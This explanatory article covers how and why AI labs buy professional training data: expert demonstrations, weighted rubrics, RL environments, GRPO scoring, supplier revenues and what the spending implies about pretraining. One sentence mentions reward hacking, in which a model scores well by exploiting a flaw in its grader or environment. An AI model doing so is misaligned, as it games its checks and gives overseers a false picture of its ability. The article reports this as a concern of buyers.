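# What paying professionals to train AI reveals about the limits of pretraining

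## What do AI labs buy from professionals, and how does it train a model?

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mainly from text. AI labs, the companies that build them, train each model to predict a very large corpus. That corpus holds much of what the professions publish, including medical textbooks and journals, court opinions, accounting standards and the filings of listed companies. Yet since about 2024 the leading labs have also paid physicians, lawyers, bankers and engineers to prepare training material. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were writing prompts and building financial models on a project at OpenAI, to help train its systems to do the same work.

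A current model can explain how a leveraged buyout works, or how hospitals treat a heart attack, without help from a banker or a cardiologist, so it is not obvious why a lab would need professionals' work. Part of the answer is that "knowing a profession" can mean at least three different things, and people arguing about expert data tend to confuse them.

The *knowledge claim* is that pretraining, the broad first stage in which a model learns to predict text, already gives the model the professional knowledge it needs. In medicine, that would mean the model can give the usual dose of a blood thinner and identify the drugs that interact with it and the patients who should avoid it.

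The *skill claim* is stronger: a pretrained model can do a profession's tasks without training designed for that profession. For example, a model might be asked to turn a forty-page hospital chart into a discharge plan that a senior physician would sign. It has to find the kidney result on page 31, recognize that it changes the dose, and leave out what the next doctor doesn't need.

The *field claim* is that a model can work reliably in a profession without first gaining experience from real use there. In a clinic, for example, no chart can fully record in advance that a patient will forget to mention a herbal remedy, that a test result will arrive two days late, and that somebody will have to notice the treatment isn't working.

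Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. Exam questions test the knowledge claim, but testing the skill claim requires someone to mark finished work, and testing the field claim requires records from practice. Labs mostly buy tasks, worked examples and marking schemes from professionals, so these purchases mainly provide evidence about the skill claim.

### From predicting text to practising tasks

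In pretraining, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts unseen text far better than it did at the start. The standard measure of its remaining prediction error is called pretraining loss. Anthropic describes the data for its Claude Fable 5 model as a mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic (computer-generated) data.

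Predicting the text of a cardiology journal well requires a good deal of knowledge about cardiology. But pretraining teaches a model to continue any text faithfully, so it will continue a muddled forum post as readily as a clinical guideline. Post-training, which means all training after pretraining, shapes that general ability into something a user can rely on for a task.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but the text is now a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good response for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a task without a response to imitate, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely.

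*DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows the whole sequence on a small scale. It started with a model pretrained on mathematical text and code, fine-tuned it on 776,000 mathematics problems with written solutions, then ran RL on about 144,000 questions from the same collection. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 46.8% after fine-tuning and 51.7% after RL. RL added no new worked solutions, so the gain came from the model's own attempts and their scores.

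Mathematics and programming suit RL because a program can check the answer to a maths problem or run tests on code. In an article for the research group Epoch AI that draws on 18 interviews with people at labs and their suppliers, Barber and Denain trace the current wave of RL training to o1, an OpenAI model trained on such problems. A discharge plan or a pitch to a client has no answer key, so somebody who knows the work has to say what a good one looks like, in a form that a training process can use.

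### Demonstrations, rubrics and simulated workplaces

The simplest thing labs buy is a demonstration, a worked example by a professional for a model to imitate. A physician might write the ideal reply to a worried parent's question, and a lab would add the question and reply to its fine-tuning data. According to El Chmouri, the bankers on OpenAI's project write a prompt in simple terms and then build the financial model themselves in Excel. They follow the industry's formatting conventions, including margin sizes and italics for percentages, and correct any problems a reviewer finds before the work goes into OpenAI's systems. The finished workbook can serve as a demonstration or as the reference a grader uses to check an AI model's attempt at the same task.

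A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a piece of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties of a rubric for language models: its criteria are written in explicit natural language, they are clearly structured, they divide the judgement into independent parts, and different evaluators can check each part and reach the same result. The finest-grained rubrics consist of yes-or-no items, which makes them useful for training. No ordinary program can mark a memo, but a second language model can answer thirty narrow questions about it, and the answers can be combined into a score.

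Experts often write rubrics that check for more than the prompt requests. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model on 1,465 tasks about long professional documents. Experts based each question on work they had recently done, and the rubrics averaged about 11 criteria. Some criteria cover what a reader would expect from the prompt. Others, which the team calls "dodged bullets", check that the answer avoids a likely mistake not mentioned in the prompt. For example, an experienced insurance adjuster knows which footnote people miss and can write a criterion to check for it.

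The third good is an RL environment with its tasks. Barber and Denain define an environment by the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects, such as files or the state of a simulated application. A task adds a prompt and a grader. In one of their examples, the environment is a clone of the Bloomberg terminal, a data service used on many financial desks. The model might have to find the five-year compound growth rate for a list of companies, and the grader checks the figures it returns. In another, the model uses an Excel clone to turn a raw dataset into a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. Engineers can build the clones, but professionals matter more for the tasks, and a single spreadsheet environment may hold hundreds of them.

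Labs use demonstrations mostly for supervised fine-tuning, and they give rubrics to the grader in RL. Environments are also mainly for RL, but a lab can keep the successful attempts from an environment and use them as fine-tuning examples, which produces demonstrations that no human performed. It can also hold tasks back to use as a test. One supplier's employee told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumber requests for tests by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) removes the grader. One copy of the model works with the rubric, and a second copy, given only the prompt, learns to match the first copy's token probabilities.

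In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly compare two goods a lab can buy in medicine, expert answers and expert rubrics. They started from a small open model and tested it on HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The model scored 20.4% after fine-tuning on expert answers and 34.8% after RL with the physicians' rubrics. The comparison somewhat favoured RL, because the test used the same kind of rubric as the RL training. When another language model wrote the rubrics using a reference answer, the score was 35.9%, about the same as with the physicians' own. Without the reference answer, it fell to 32.0%. Some of an expert's knowledge can evidently reach the grader through a good answer that a language model turns into criteria.

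### One banking task, from the prompt to a score

An investment banking task from *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) shows how these parts fit together. *BankerToolBench* is a published benchmark of 100 tasks that bankers wrote for Handshake AI, one of the companies that supply labs with expert data. Its creators ask others not to train on it, but it has the same components as training material, and they used it in a small training trial of their own.

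In one task the model plays an analyst at a large bank. A managing director is thinking of proposing that Raytheon buy General Dynamics, and a vice president wants an Excel workbook that models the deal. It must show whether the purchase would raise or lower Raytheon's earnings per share, which bankers call accretion or dilution. The offer is 20% above General Dynamics' share price, with 60% paid in new Raytheon shares and the rest in cash, most of it borrowed. The workbook needs three drop-down menus, one of which switches between refinancing General Dynamics' existing debt and taking it over. Every formula must link to a cell, and dollar figures must appear in millions with one decimal place.

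The banker who writes such a prompt then does the job, which took five hours on average across the benchmark and as many as 21. The banker compares the result with an existing AI system's attempt and writes a rubric to catch the differences that matter. A second banker reviews everything, and two more have to accept it. The rubric for the merger task has 167 criteria, each graded pass or fail. A criterion has a weight of 1 if it is nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical.

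The model then does the task in a sealed-off computer with Python, spreadsheet software and some input files. It also has three tools for looking up market data, official company filings and company logos. It can't see the rubric or the banker's workbook. After the model saves its own workbook, the grader opens the file and checks it against each criterion. The grader is another language model with access to the same software.

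Lau and colleagues show part of the result for an agent running on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. One critical criterion requires the money raised to equal the money spent, at $122.6 billion, give or take 5%. The agent's total was $119.3 billion, so it passed. Another requires the balance sheet to balance, and it didn't because the agent had left out $1.8 billion of minority interest, the share of Raytheon's subsidiaries that belongs to outside owners. A third requires formulas instead of typed-in numbers, and the grader found that the agent had typed in a net income figure.

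The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight:

**score = (sum of weights of satisfied criteria) ÷ (sum of all weights)**

On those three criteria alone, each with a weight of 10, the agent would score 10 out of 30, or about 0.33. Over all 167 criteria, it scored 0.54. Yet its main answer, a 15.2% rise in earnings per share, was close to the 14.5% in the banker's workbook. A grader that checked only this percentage, and allowed a small margin of error, could have given full marks to a file with a broken balance sheet.

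Gunjal and colleagues use the same formula in their training runs, and note that a mathematics problem with one right answer is a rubric with a single criterion. Mehta and colleagues adjust the formula by counting dodged-bullet criteria only as penalties and not letting a score fall below zero. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grading model the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which worked slightly better than adding up the weights. The 34.8% and 35.9% above come from the version with the overall rating.

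### From scores to weights

A score of 0.54 does not by itself tell a training process what to change. Is 0.54 good for this task or bad? An older method, proximal policy optimization, answers the question with a second neural network that estimates how well the model ought to do. That network is typically about as large as the model itself, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the average score of the group becomes the yardstick. Each attempt receives an *advantage*:

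**advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation**

If a model builds the merger workbook four times and scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, its mean score is 1.8 ÷ 4 = 0.45. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The squared distances are 0.0625, 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.1225, which average 0.0475, so the standard deviation is about 0.22.

| Attempt | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
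|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.35 | +1.61 |

The last column determines the weight update. Training makes the tokens of the fourth attempt more probable in the situations where the model produced them, and the tokens of the first attempt less probable, by an amount that depends on the advantage. To keep a single lucky workbook from changing the model too much, GRPO penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model and caps the benefit from changing any one token's probability. In the training run of Mehta and colleagues, an update gains nothing further once it has made a token 28% more likely than before, or 20% less likely. The model then attempts more tasks with its new weights, and the cycle repeats. Over that training run, the model's average score on its training tasks rose from 0.37 in the first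 tenth to 0.67 in the final tenth.

This method is imprecise because, in its basic version, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the fourth workbook has an excellent debt schedule but a wrong tax rate, the update reinforces both. The error fades only if it also appears in attempts that score badly, which is one reason training takes so many attempts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, Gunjal and colleagues used 16, and Mehta and colleagues used eight.

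GRPO also judges each attempt relative to the others in its group. An attempt that scores 0.4 gets a slight push downwards in the table, but it would get a push upwards if the others had scored 0.2. Only the relative spacing of the scores matters, so scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08 would give the same four advantages as those in the table, even though all four workbooks would be dreadful. This helps explain the appeal of long rubrics. Four bad workbooks would all get the same score under a simple pass or fail, whereas grading them on 167 criteria will usually show that one is a little less bad.

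### Why some attempts have to succeed

If all four workbooks score 0.4, the mean is also 0.4, so each score differs from the mean by zero. The standard deviation is zero too, but in practice the software adds a tiny number to the denominator, so each advantage comes out as zero. The same happens if all four score 0 or all four score 1. Because no attempt scored better than another, the model can't learn anything from the scores. As *VeriGate* (2026) notes, the penalty for drifting from the reference copy can still change the weights, but that change carries no information about how to do the task.

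A model that always succeeds at a task has little left to learn from it, so constant failure is the more serious problem. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) calls tasks that a model always fails "cliffs" and observes that they lie at the edge of the model's ability, where a training signal would be most useful. A model can get past a cliff only indirectly, by improving on similar tasks of moderate difficulty until one of its attempts at the hard task succeeds.

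Buyers of training tasks specify how often a model should succeed at them. Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, that is about 8% with eight attempts, 47% with 64 and 72% with 128. If *p* is zero, more attempts won't help. A rare success also gets much more weight in training than a failure. With pass-or-fail scoring, a single success among 64 attempts receives an advantage of about +7.9, while each of the 63 failures receives about −0.13.

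A zero pass rate can also mean that nobody could pass the task, because a file is missing or the grader is faulty. A supplier's founder told Barber and Denain that such a task is suspect unless a second expert has solved it without seeing the answer. Buyers also worry about reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grader or environment.

Some tasks in the banking benchmark gave small models no training signal. For their training trial, Lau and colleagues had two small open models, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 32B, attempt each task 16 times. Over half of the attempts scored zero, often because the model never produced a usable file, and more than 85% earned less than a tenth of the available marks. Of the 80 tasks set aside for training, the team had to drop 20 for the smaller model and eight for the larger because all 16 attempts had scored the same. Training on the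 remaining tasks with a variant of GRPO raised the smaller model's average score on 20 unseen tasks from 1% to 13%, and the larger one's from 3% to 12%. Both models improved, but this was a single small experiment, and their scores were still too low to be useful to a bank.

So RL of this kind depends heavily on what a model can already do. It makes good behaviour more frequent, but the model must first produce some, which it learns to do from pretraining or from demonstrations in fine-tuning. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested how strict this dependence is. Their starting model never produced a correct answer on a task of finding a path through a graph. They tried methods that give credit for partial progress, encourage more varied attempts or assign credit more precisely, but the model still never solved it. When they added easier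 versions of the problem to the training set, without changing the RL algorithm, the model eventually solved the hard version too.

Other methods add a hint to the prompt. *MENTOR* (2026) does this for tasks on which every attempt has failed, so that some of the new attempts succeed and their scores differ again. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar, after finding that many of its 64,000 training problems went unsolved for long stretches of a run, especially with a weaker model. These remedies reduce the dependence on pretraining but don't remove it, because the model still has to solve the easier problem or make use of the hint. Pretraining seems to determine where this kind of training can start, but it is much less clear that it determines where the training has to stop.

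People who commission tasks therefore have to match the difficulty to a particular model at a particular point in its training. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a sensible mix as some tasks with a 0% success rate, some at 5% and some at 30%, expecting the 0% tasks to become learnable as training continues. At around 70%, a lab might drop a task and look for something harder. A merger-modeling task that a small open model always fails may be good practice for a stronger model and no longer useful for the one after that.

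## How much do labs spend on it, and for which professions?

Labs have to keep buying new training tasks because models outgrow the old ones. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge by Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field, found no good statistics on what labs spend on training data. Investors and industry insiders roughly estimated the total for 2025 at more than $10 billion, most of it from about five companies. Other figures come from leaked documents, interviews, job adverts and announcements by data sellers, and they often measure different things.

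### From $5 an hour to $150

AI companies paid people to prepare training data long before they sought professionals such as bankers. From 2020 to 2022 suppliers mainly labelled large datasets, according to Contrary Research's profile of Surge AI, one of the suppliers. They then hired people to write example answers for chatbots and to judge which of two answers was better. In 2024 demand began to shift towards simulated workplaces for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software.

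Much of the older work was cheap, and some still is. Contrary Research reports that most of Surge's competitors use workers in poorer countries who earn about $5 an hour. In 2022 Surge rechecked a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had labelled by emotion, and judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. Someone had labelled a sarcastic post about cold McDonald's food as "love". Surge had a motive to find mistakes, since it charges more than its rivals. Still, labellers who don't know the idiom will plausibly miss sarcasm, and those who have never built a merger model are even less likely to spot a bad one.

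By August 2026 Surge's subsidiary Data Annotation was advertising $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. In November 2025 Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruiting platform, offered $20 to $185 an hour for roles that included medical secretaries, film directors and private detectives, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. Surge offered startup chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour, but such rates are far from typical.

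The bankers on OpenAI's project, code-named Mercury, earned $150 an hour, El Chmouri reported in October 2025. They had worked at firms such as JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Evercore and KKR, and some participants were still studying for an MBA. Applicants talked to a chatbot for about 20 minutes, took a test on financial statements and then built a model. Each contractor was expected to submit one financial model a week.

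On those terms, 100 bankers would earn roughly $75,000 a week in total, or about $4 million a year, if each model took five hours, the average for a task in the banking benchmark described earlier. If each took 21 hours, the benchmark's longest, they would earn about $16 million a year. OpenAI would probably also pay a supplier's fee, since it says that outside companies recruit, manage and pay its experts. Even so, this much-discussed project was probably a small item in OpenAI's budget.

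OpenAI has also asked professionals for work they had already done. In January 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI and the supplier Handshake AI wanted contractors to upload real files from past or current jobs, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, contractors were to pair each file with the original request, such as a manager's instruction, and to favour complex work that had taken a long time. OpenAI supplied a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help them remove private or proprietary information. These files record what a real manager asked for, which an invented task can only imitate, but the contractor's former employer may own them.

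Other professionals invent companies. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature that 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. Some had joined "world-building" projects, in which lawyers, consultants, teachers or bankers role-play a team from their profession. One team might produce a hundred or more files about a fictional mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then uses the files to write tasks that a model fails.

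Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, the requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. After the limit for a task dropped from eight hours to three and a half, one retail expert began asking ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write questions that would stump them. Data companies strictly forbid this because they sell verified human expertise. At least some of the expert work labs buy therefore comes partly from chatbots, but how much is not publicly known.

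### The price of a task

The best public evidence on prices comes from the interviews by Barber and Denain. Several interviewees agreed that a task costs $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Buyers pay about four to five times as much for a task or environment if the supplier can't also sell it to other labs.

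OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to train an agent that uses a browser, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel's (2026) analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. A copy costs about $20,000, so even 500 would cost only about $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. A high-quality copy of a complicated product, such as the messaging service Slack, can cost around $300,000. Labs buy most environments for RL and far fewer for benchmarks.

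Quality varies a good deal. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain about copies of websites that were too buggy to train on. A supplier's founder said that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. The price of a good task therefore has to cover the reviewers' time as well as the writer's, as with Lau and colleagues' banking tasks.

### Tasks also need computing power

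In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development, which is about $19 billion, roughly double the 2025 figure. Anthropic's environments would cost about 5% as much as OpenAI's computing.

The comparison is loose because it involves two companies, and one figure is a budget under discussion, not money spent. It also leaves out demonstrations and other expert data that Anthropic might buy separately. But even $3 billion would be less than a sixth of OpenAI's computing bill.

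Buying a task also commits a lab to paying for the computing needed to train on it. Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, estimates this at about $2,400 per task. Suppose a lab spent $1 billion on tasks alone, at the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave:

| Price per task | Tasks bought with $1 billion | Computing cost of training on them |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |
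| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion |

With the cheapest tasks, the lab would spend twelve times as much on training as on the tasks themselves, so a badly written $200 task can waste $2,400 of computing. Mechanize, which specialises in software engineering tasks, has an interest in persuading labs of this. The true cost must vary with task length and the number of attempts.

The totals in the table are also far larger than the training sets that have become public. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. Half a million tasks would be about twenty times as many. A real $1 billion budget would probably buy fewer tasks, with much of the money going to software copies, exclusive rights and unusually difficult work.

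### What the suppliers earn

Suppliers' revenue also indicates how much labs spend, though customers can leave quickly. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale, which had become part-owned by a competitor, and Surge and Mercor picked up much of the business.

A single revenue figure for Mercor can be misleading. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That puts its 2025 sales at about $361 million. Sacra's *Mercor*, an outside estimate, gives $760 million for the end of 2025, but this is an annualised rate, which assumes that revenue from a short recent period continues at the same pace for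 a full year. For a company growing this fast, that rate can be double the year's actual sales.

In July 2026 Mercor said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). That is about $167 million a month, compared with an average of $102 million a month in the first half of the year. Sacra estimates that the annualised rate had reached $3 billion by the end of October. This income is less dependable than "recurring" suggests, since Meta paused all its work with Mercor after a security breach in March.

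These figures are also gross revenue, meaning what customers pay before Mercor pays its contractors. About two-thirds goes to the contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Mercor therefore kept roughly $200 million of the $614 million to cover its other costs and any profit. Gross revenue is still the better guide to what labs spend. About 91% of it, or some $559 million in six months, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products.

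On November 10, 2026, Mercor announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation in October 2025. Some of the money went to employees selling their shares, according to the chief executive's announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). In July, Mercor had bought Deeptune, which spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. The companies didn't disclose the price, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026). Mercor, which mainly supplied experts, can now also supply the simulated software in which models attempt the experts' tasks.

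Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and entered the data business in 2025. Its annualised revenue from AI training has since risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Surge's latest published revenue is for 2024, and estimates of Scale's revenue for that year vary widely.

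| Supplier | Revenue | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | Gross sales, first half of 2026 | Company documents, via The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion | Annualised gross rate, October 2026 | Estimate by Sacra |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion | Annualised gross rate, AI training only, 2026 | Hornstein and Weinberg |
| Surge | $1.2 billion | Revenue for 2024 | Company figure, via Contrary Research |
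| Scale | $870 million | Revenue for 2024 | Contrary Research |
| Scale | Over $1.4 billion | Revenue for 2024 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Turing | About $300 million | Annual recurring revenue, undated | Company figure, via Contrary Research |

These figures add up to less than $4 billion, far below the $10 billion that insiders estimated for 2025. The total includes Mercor's actual sales for that year, the 2024 revenue of Surge and Scale (using the higher figure for Scale), Turing's $300 million and Handshake's earlier rate of $550 million. The rest may have gone to smaller suppliers and in-house teams, or the estimate may be too high.

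Contrary Research gives a much larger estimate, $35 billion to $70 billion a year, but on a weaker basis. It starts from the roughly $700 billion that five big American technology companies are investing in 2026, assumes that half goes on computing, and puts data spending at 10 to 20% of that half. The 10 to 20% figure comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data, and much of the $700 billion pays for equipment not used to train models.

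Contrary Research reports that the six leading Chinese labs also spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers. Mercor, one of those suppliers, plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### The professions behind the totals

None of these figures shows how much labs spend on medicine compared with law or banking. Kourabi and Patel think coding is in the greatest demand and that spending is also rising on photography, music and design. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected strong growth in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One thought mathematics might be shrinking.

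Job adverts show a much wider range. Dzieza found suppliers looking for chefs, archivists, wildlife conservation scientists, police sergeants and an expert in the humour of North American teenagers. But adverts don't show how much is spent on each profession, since a supplier might hire one police sergeant and a thousand lawyers. The size of a supplier's network doesn't show spending either. Mercor claims more than five million experts, but about 30,000 were working in a given week when Dzieza reported on it. Many of them work part-time, like the San Francisco children's hospital doctor in Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), who put in ten hours a week.

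Confidentiality agreements hide much of the rest. Contractors often know a project only by its code name and the buyer only as "the client". One founder told Barber and Denain that even suppliers can't always tell whether a lab uses their environments for RL or to produce examples for fine-tuning.

In-house work is even harder to measure. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data and runs Feather, a private platform for contractors, according to Kourabi and Patel, while xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" from the start. Google already owns Sheets and Docs, so it has less need to buy copies of office software. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs were doing substantially more of this work themselves, which saves labs the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. If that continues, suppliers' revenue could fall while labs' total spending on professional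 expertise rises.

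## Does the spending show that pretraining is not enough?

Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for lawyers willing to help train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). It is tempting to conclude that pretraining has failed to teach the models law. That may be right, but getting there from a pay rate takes several steps:

1. AI labs pay professionals large sums for tasks, worked examples and rubrics.
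2. A lab buys such data only if it expects the data to be worth more than the price, given the model it has today.
3. The data can be worth that much only if today's model can't do the work well enough without it.
4. So labs expect that today's models can't do professional work well enough without such data.
5. If pretraining hasn't taught models to do the work by now, later pretraining won't either.
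6. So pretraining is not enough.

The spending records confirm step 1. Step 2 is true of almost any business, but it concerns what a lab expects, and the lab can be wrong. Step 3 is less certain, because a lab might buy expert data for reasons other than a gap in its model's skills. The purchases don't support step 5. A lab decides what to buy based on the model it has, so an invoice from 2026 is not evidence about a model that will be pretrained in 2029.

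### What the purchases imply for each claim

Unless some other motive explains the purchases, they count against the skill claim for today's models. A lab wouldn't pay bankers to build merger workbooks if its pretrained model already built them to a bank's standard. Outside testing also counts against the claim. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the group had given six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee. Those models had also been through post-training, so the labs' purchases so far have not closed the gap on this kind of work. Epoch is a single research organisation, though, and its tasks may be harder or easier for a model than a bank's.

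The same purchases show little about the knowledge claim. A model may know that weak kidneys lower the safe dose of a drug and still miss the kidney result on page 31 of the chart. A lab could check whether the model lacks the knowledge by asking it for the bare fact before training it on any discharge plans. Some of what labs buy is probably new knowledge. In *AI 数据公司凶猛*, a Chinese article on the data companies, Huang Xiaoyi and Wang Zhaoyang (2026) point out that the choices a lawyer makes in revising a contract never fully reach the public web. But an order for 1,000 contract tasks includes both unwritten knowledge and practice in using what textbooks already cover, and the price doesn't show how much of each the lab is buying.

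The purchases are not evidence for or against the field claim. A lab that buys a copy of a Bloomberg terminal evidently thinks simulated practice is useful, but this may be because a simulator is enough or because no bank will let the lab's model practise on live accounts.

### Other reasons to buy

A lab would need professionals even if its model already did their work perfectly, because somebody would have to confirm that it did. Tests also have to be replaced. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and Huang and Wang report that 59.4% of 138 problems checked had serious faults. We can tell whether labs buy tasks for testing or for training by looking at how they use them after delivery. By the supplier's estimate given earlier, labs make 10 or 20 requests for RL for every request for tests, so testing can't explain most of the buying.

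A less respectable motive, raising a model's place on public leaderboards, is harder to rule out. Huang and Wang also relay unconfirmed reports of buyers paying for questions for this purpose. The questions are used in training, but such a buyer wants the score more than the skill. Comparing a model's leaderboard results with its results on private tasks of the same kind would reveal this, because a model drilled for the leaderboard should do noticeably worse on the private tasks.

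A more serious rival explanation is that labs pay professionals to save time. Even if a model pretrained in 2028 will build good merger workbooks unaided, a lab competing for banks' business in 2026 would still pay bankers now rather than wait two years. An algorithm researcher told Huang and Wang that new algorithms take ever more effort, time and money to develop and prove, and they add that training on professionals' material tends to show results sooner.

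A lab could test whether it pays professionals out of impatience or lasting need by keeping its old tasks and trying them on each new pretrained model before any post-training. The prompts would need a few worked examples, since a raw pretrained model only continues text. If success rates climbed from one pretrained model to the next, the earlier purchases gave the lab abilities sooner than pretraining would have. If they stayed near zero while the post-trained versions improved, the purchases supplied something that pretraining did not. Labs already measure success rates when they choose tasks, so compiling the record would take little extra work.

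Expert data also costs so little compared with computing that a lab might buy it for a very small improvement. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates $2,400 in computing per task, assuming five training runs at $480 each, with 64 attempts per run, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. A batch of 1,000 tasks bought at $500 each would then cost $2.9 million, including $2.4 million for computing.

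Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei*) that the company had started the year with annualised revenue of about $10 billion. The batch would pay for itself if it raised a year's revenue by 0.03%, leaving aside the cost of serving the extra customers. Even if Anthropic thought the batch had only a one-in-ten chance of working, a potential gain of 0.3% would justify buying it. A purchase of this size is therefore compatible with the model already being nearly good enough.

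The excuse doesn't apply to the whole programme. The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments would have been a tenth of that revenue. Ryan Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that Anthropic might be spending $6 billion in total in 2025, and $1 billion would have been about a sixth of that. Few companies spend such a large share of their money on something they expect to make no real difference.

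Huang and Wang report that model developers have begun to calculate returns and run ablations, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. An ablation here means training the same model with and without a batch of data and comparing the results. A lab that bought data only because it was cheap would be unlikely to do this. The blacklisting also implies that some earlier purchases taught the models little, so spending is a poor measure of how much the models learned.

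Rivalry between labs raises the bill. If a lab pays four or five times the ordinary price for exclusive use of a task, 75 to 80% of its money goes on keeping the task from competitors. But exclusivity has no value unless the task is useful to somebody, so rivalry explains how much labs spend better than why they spend at all. A lab might also start buying tasks because its rivals do, without having found any weakness in its own model. Comparing the lab's purchase dates with its own test results would show whether it found a weakness before it started buying.

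The public evidence on this point is ambiguous. Huang and Wang say that Chinese labs took up the American practice six months to a year later. The Chinese labs may have been imitating the American ones, or they may have reached the same stage of development later. A supplier told Huang and Wang that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, seldom buys from outside. Moonshot may make what it needs in-house, so this shows only that a large lab can do without much outside supply.

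Finally, a lab unsure which kind of training will work might buy a little of everything. Its contracts should then be short, and many should end early. One of the workers in the feature that 科技迷M published joined several hundred others on a project that stopped two days after she started, and a manager announced its cancellation a few days later. That looks like hedging, but a budget cut or a quality problem would look the same to the workers. Renewals are better evidence, because a lab that was only hedging would stop buying the kinds of data that failed ablations. Growing sales through 2026 suggest that much of the data passed, or that labs still had high hopes for it.

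None of these motives removes the case against the skill claim for today's models. Time-saving comes closest to undermining the further conclusion that pretraining is not enough, because if the spending is meant to save time, models lack the skill now but may not always lack it.

### Patel's dilemma

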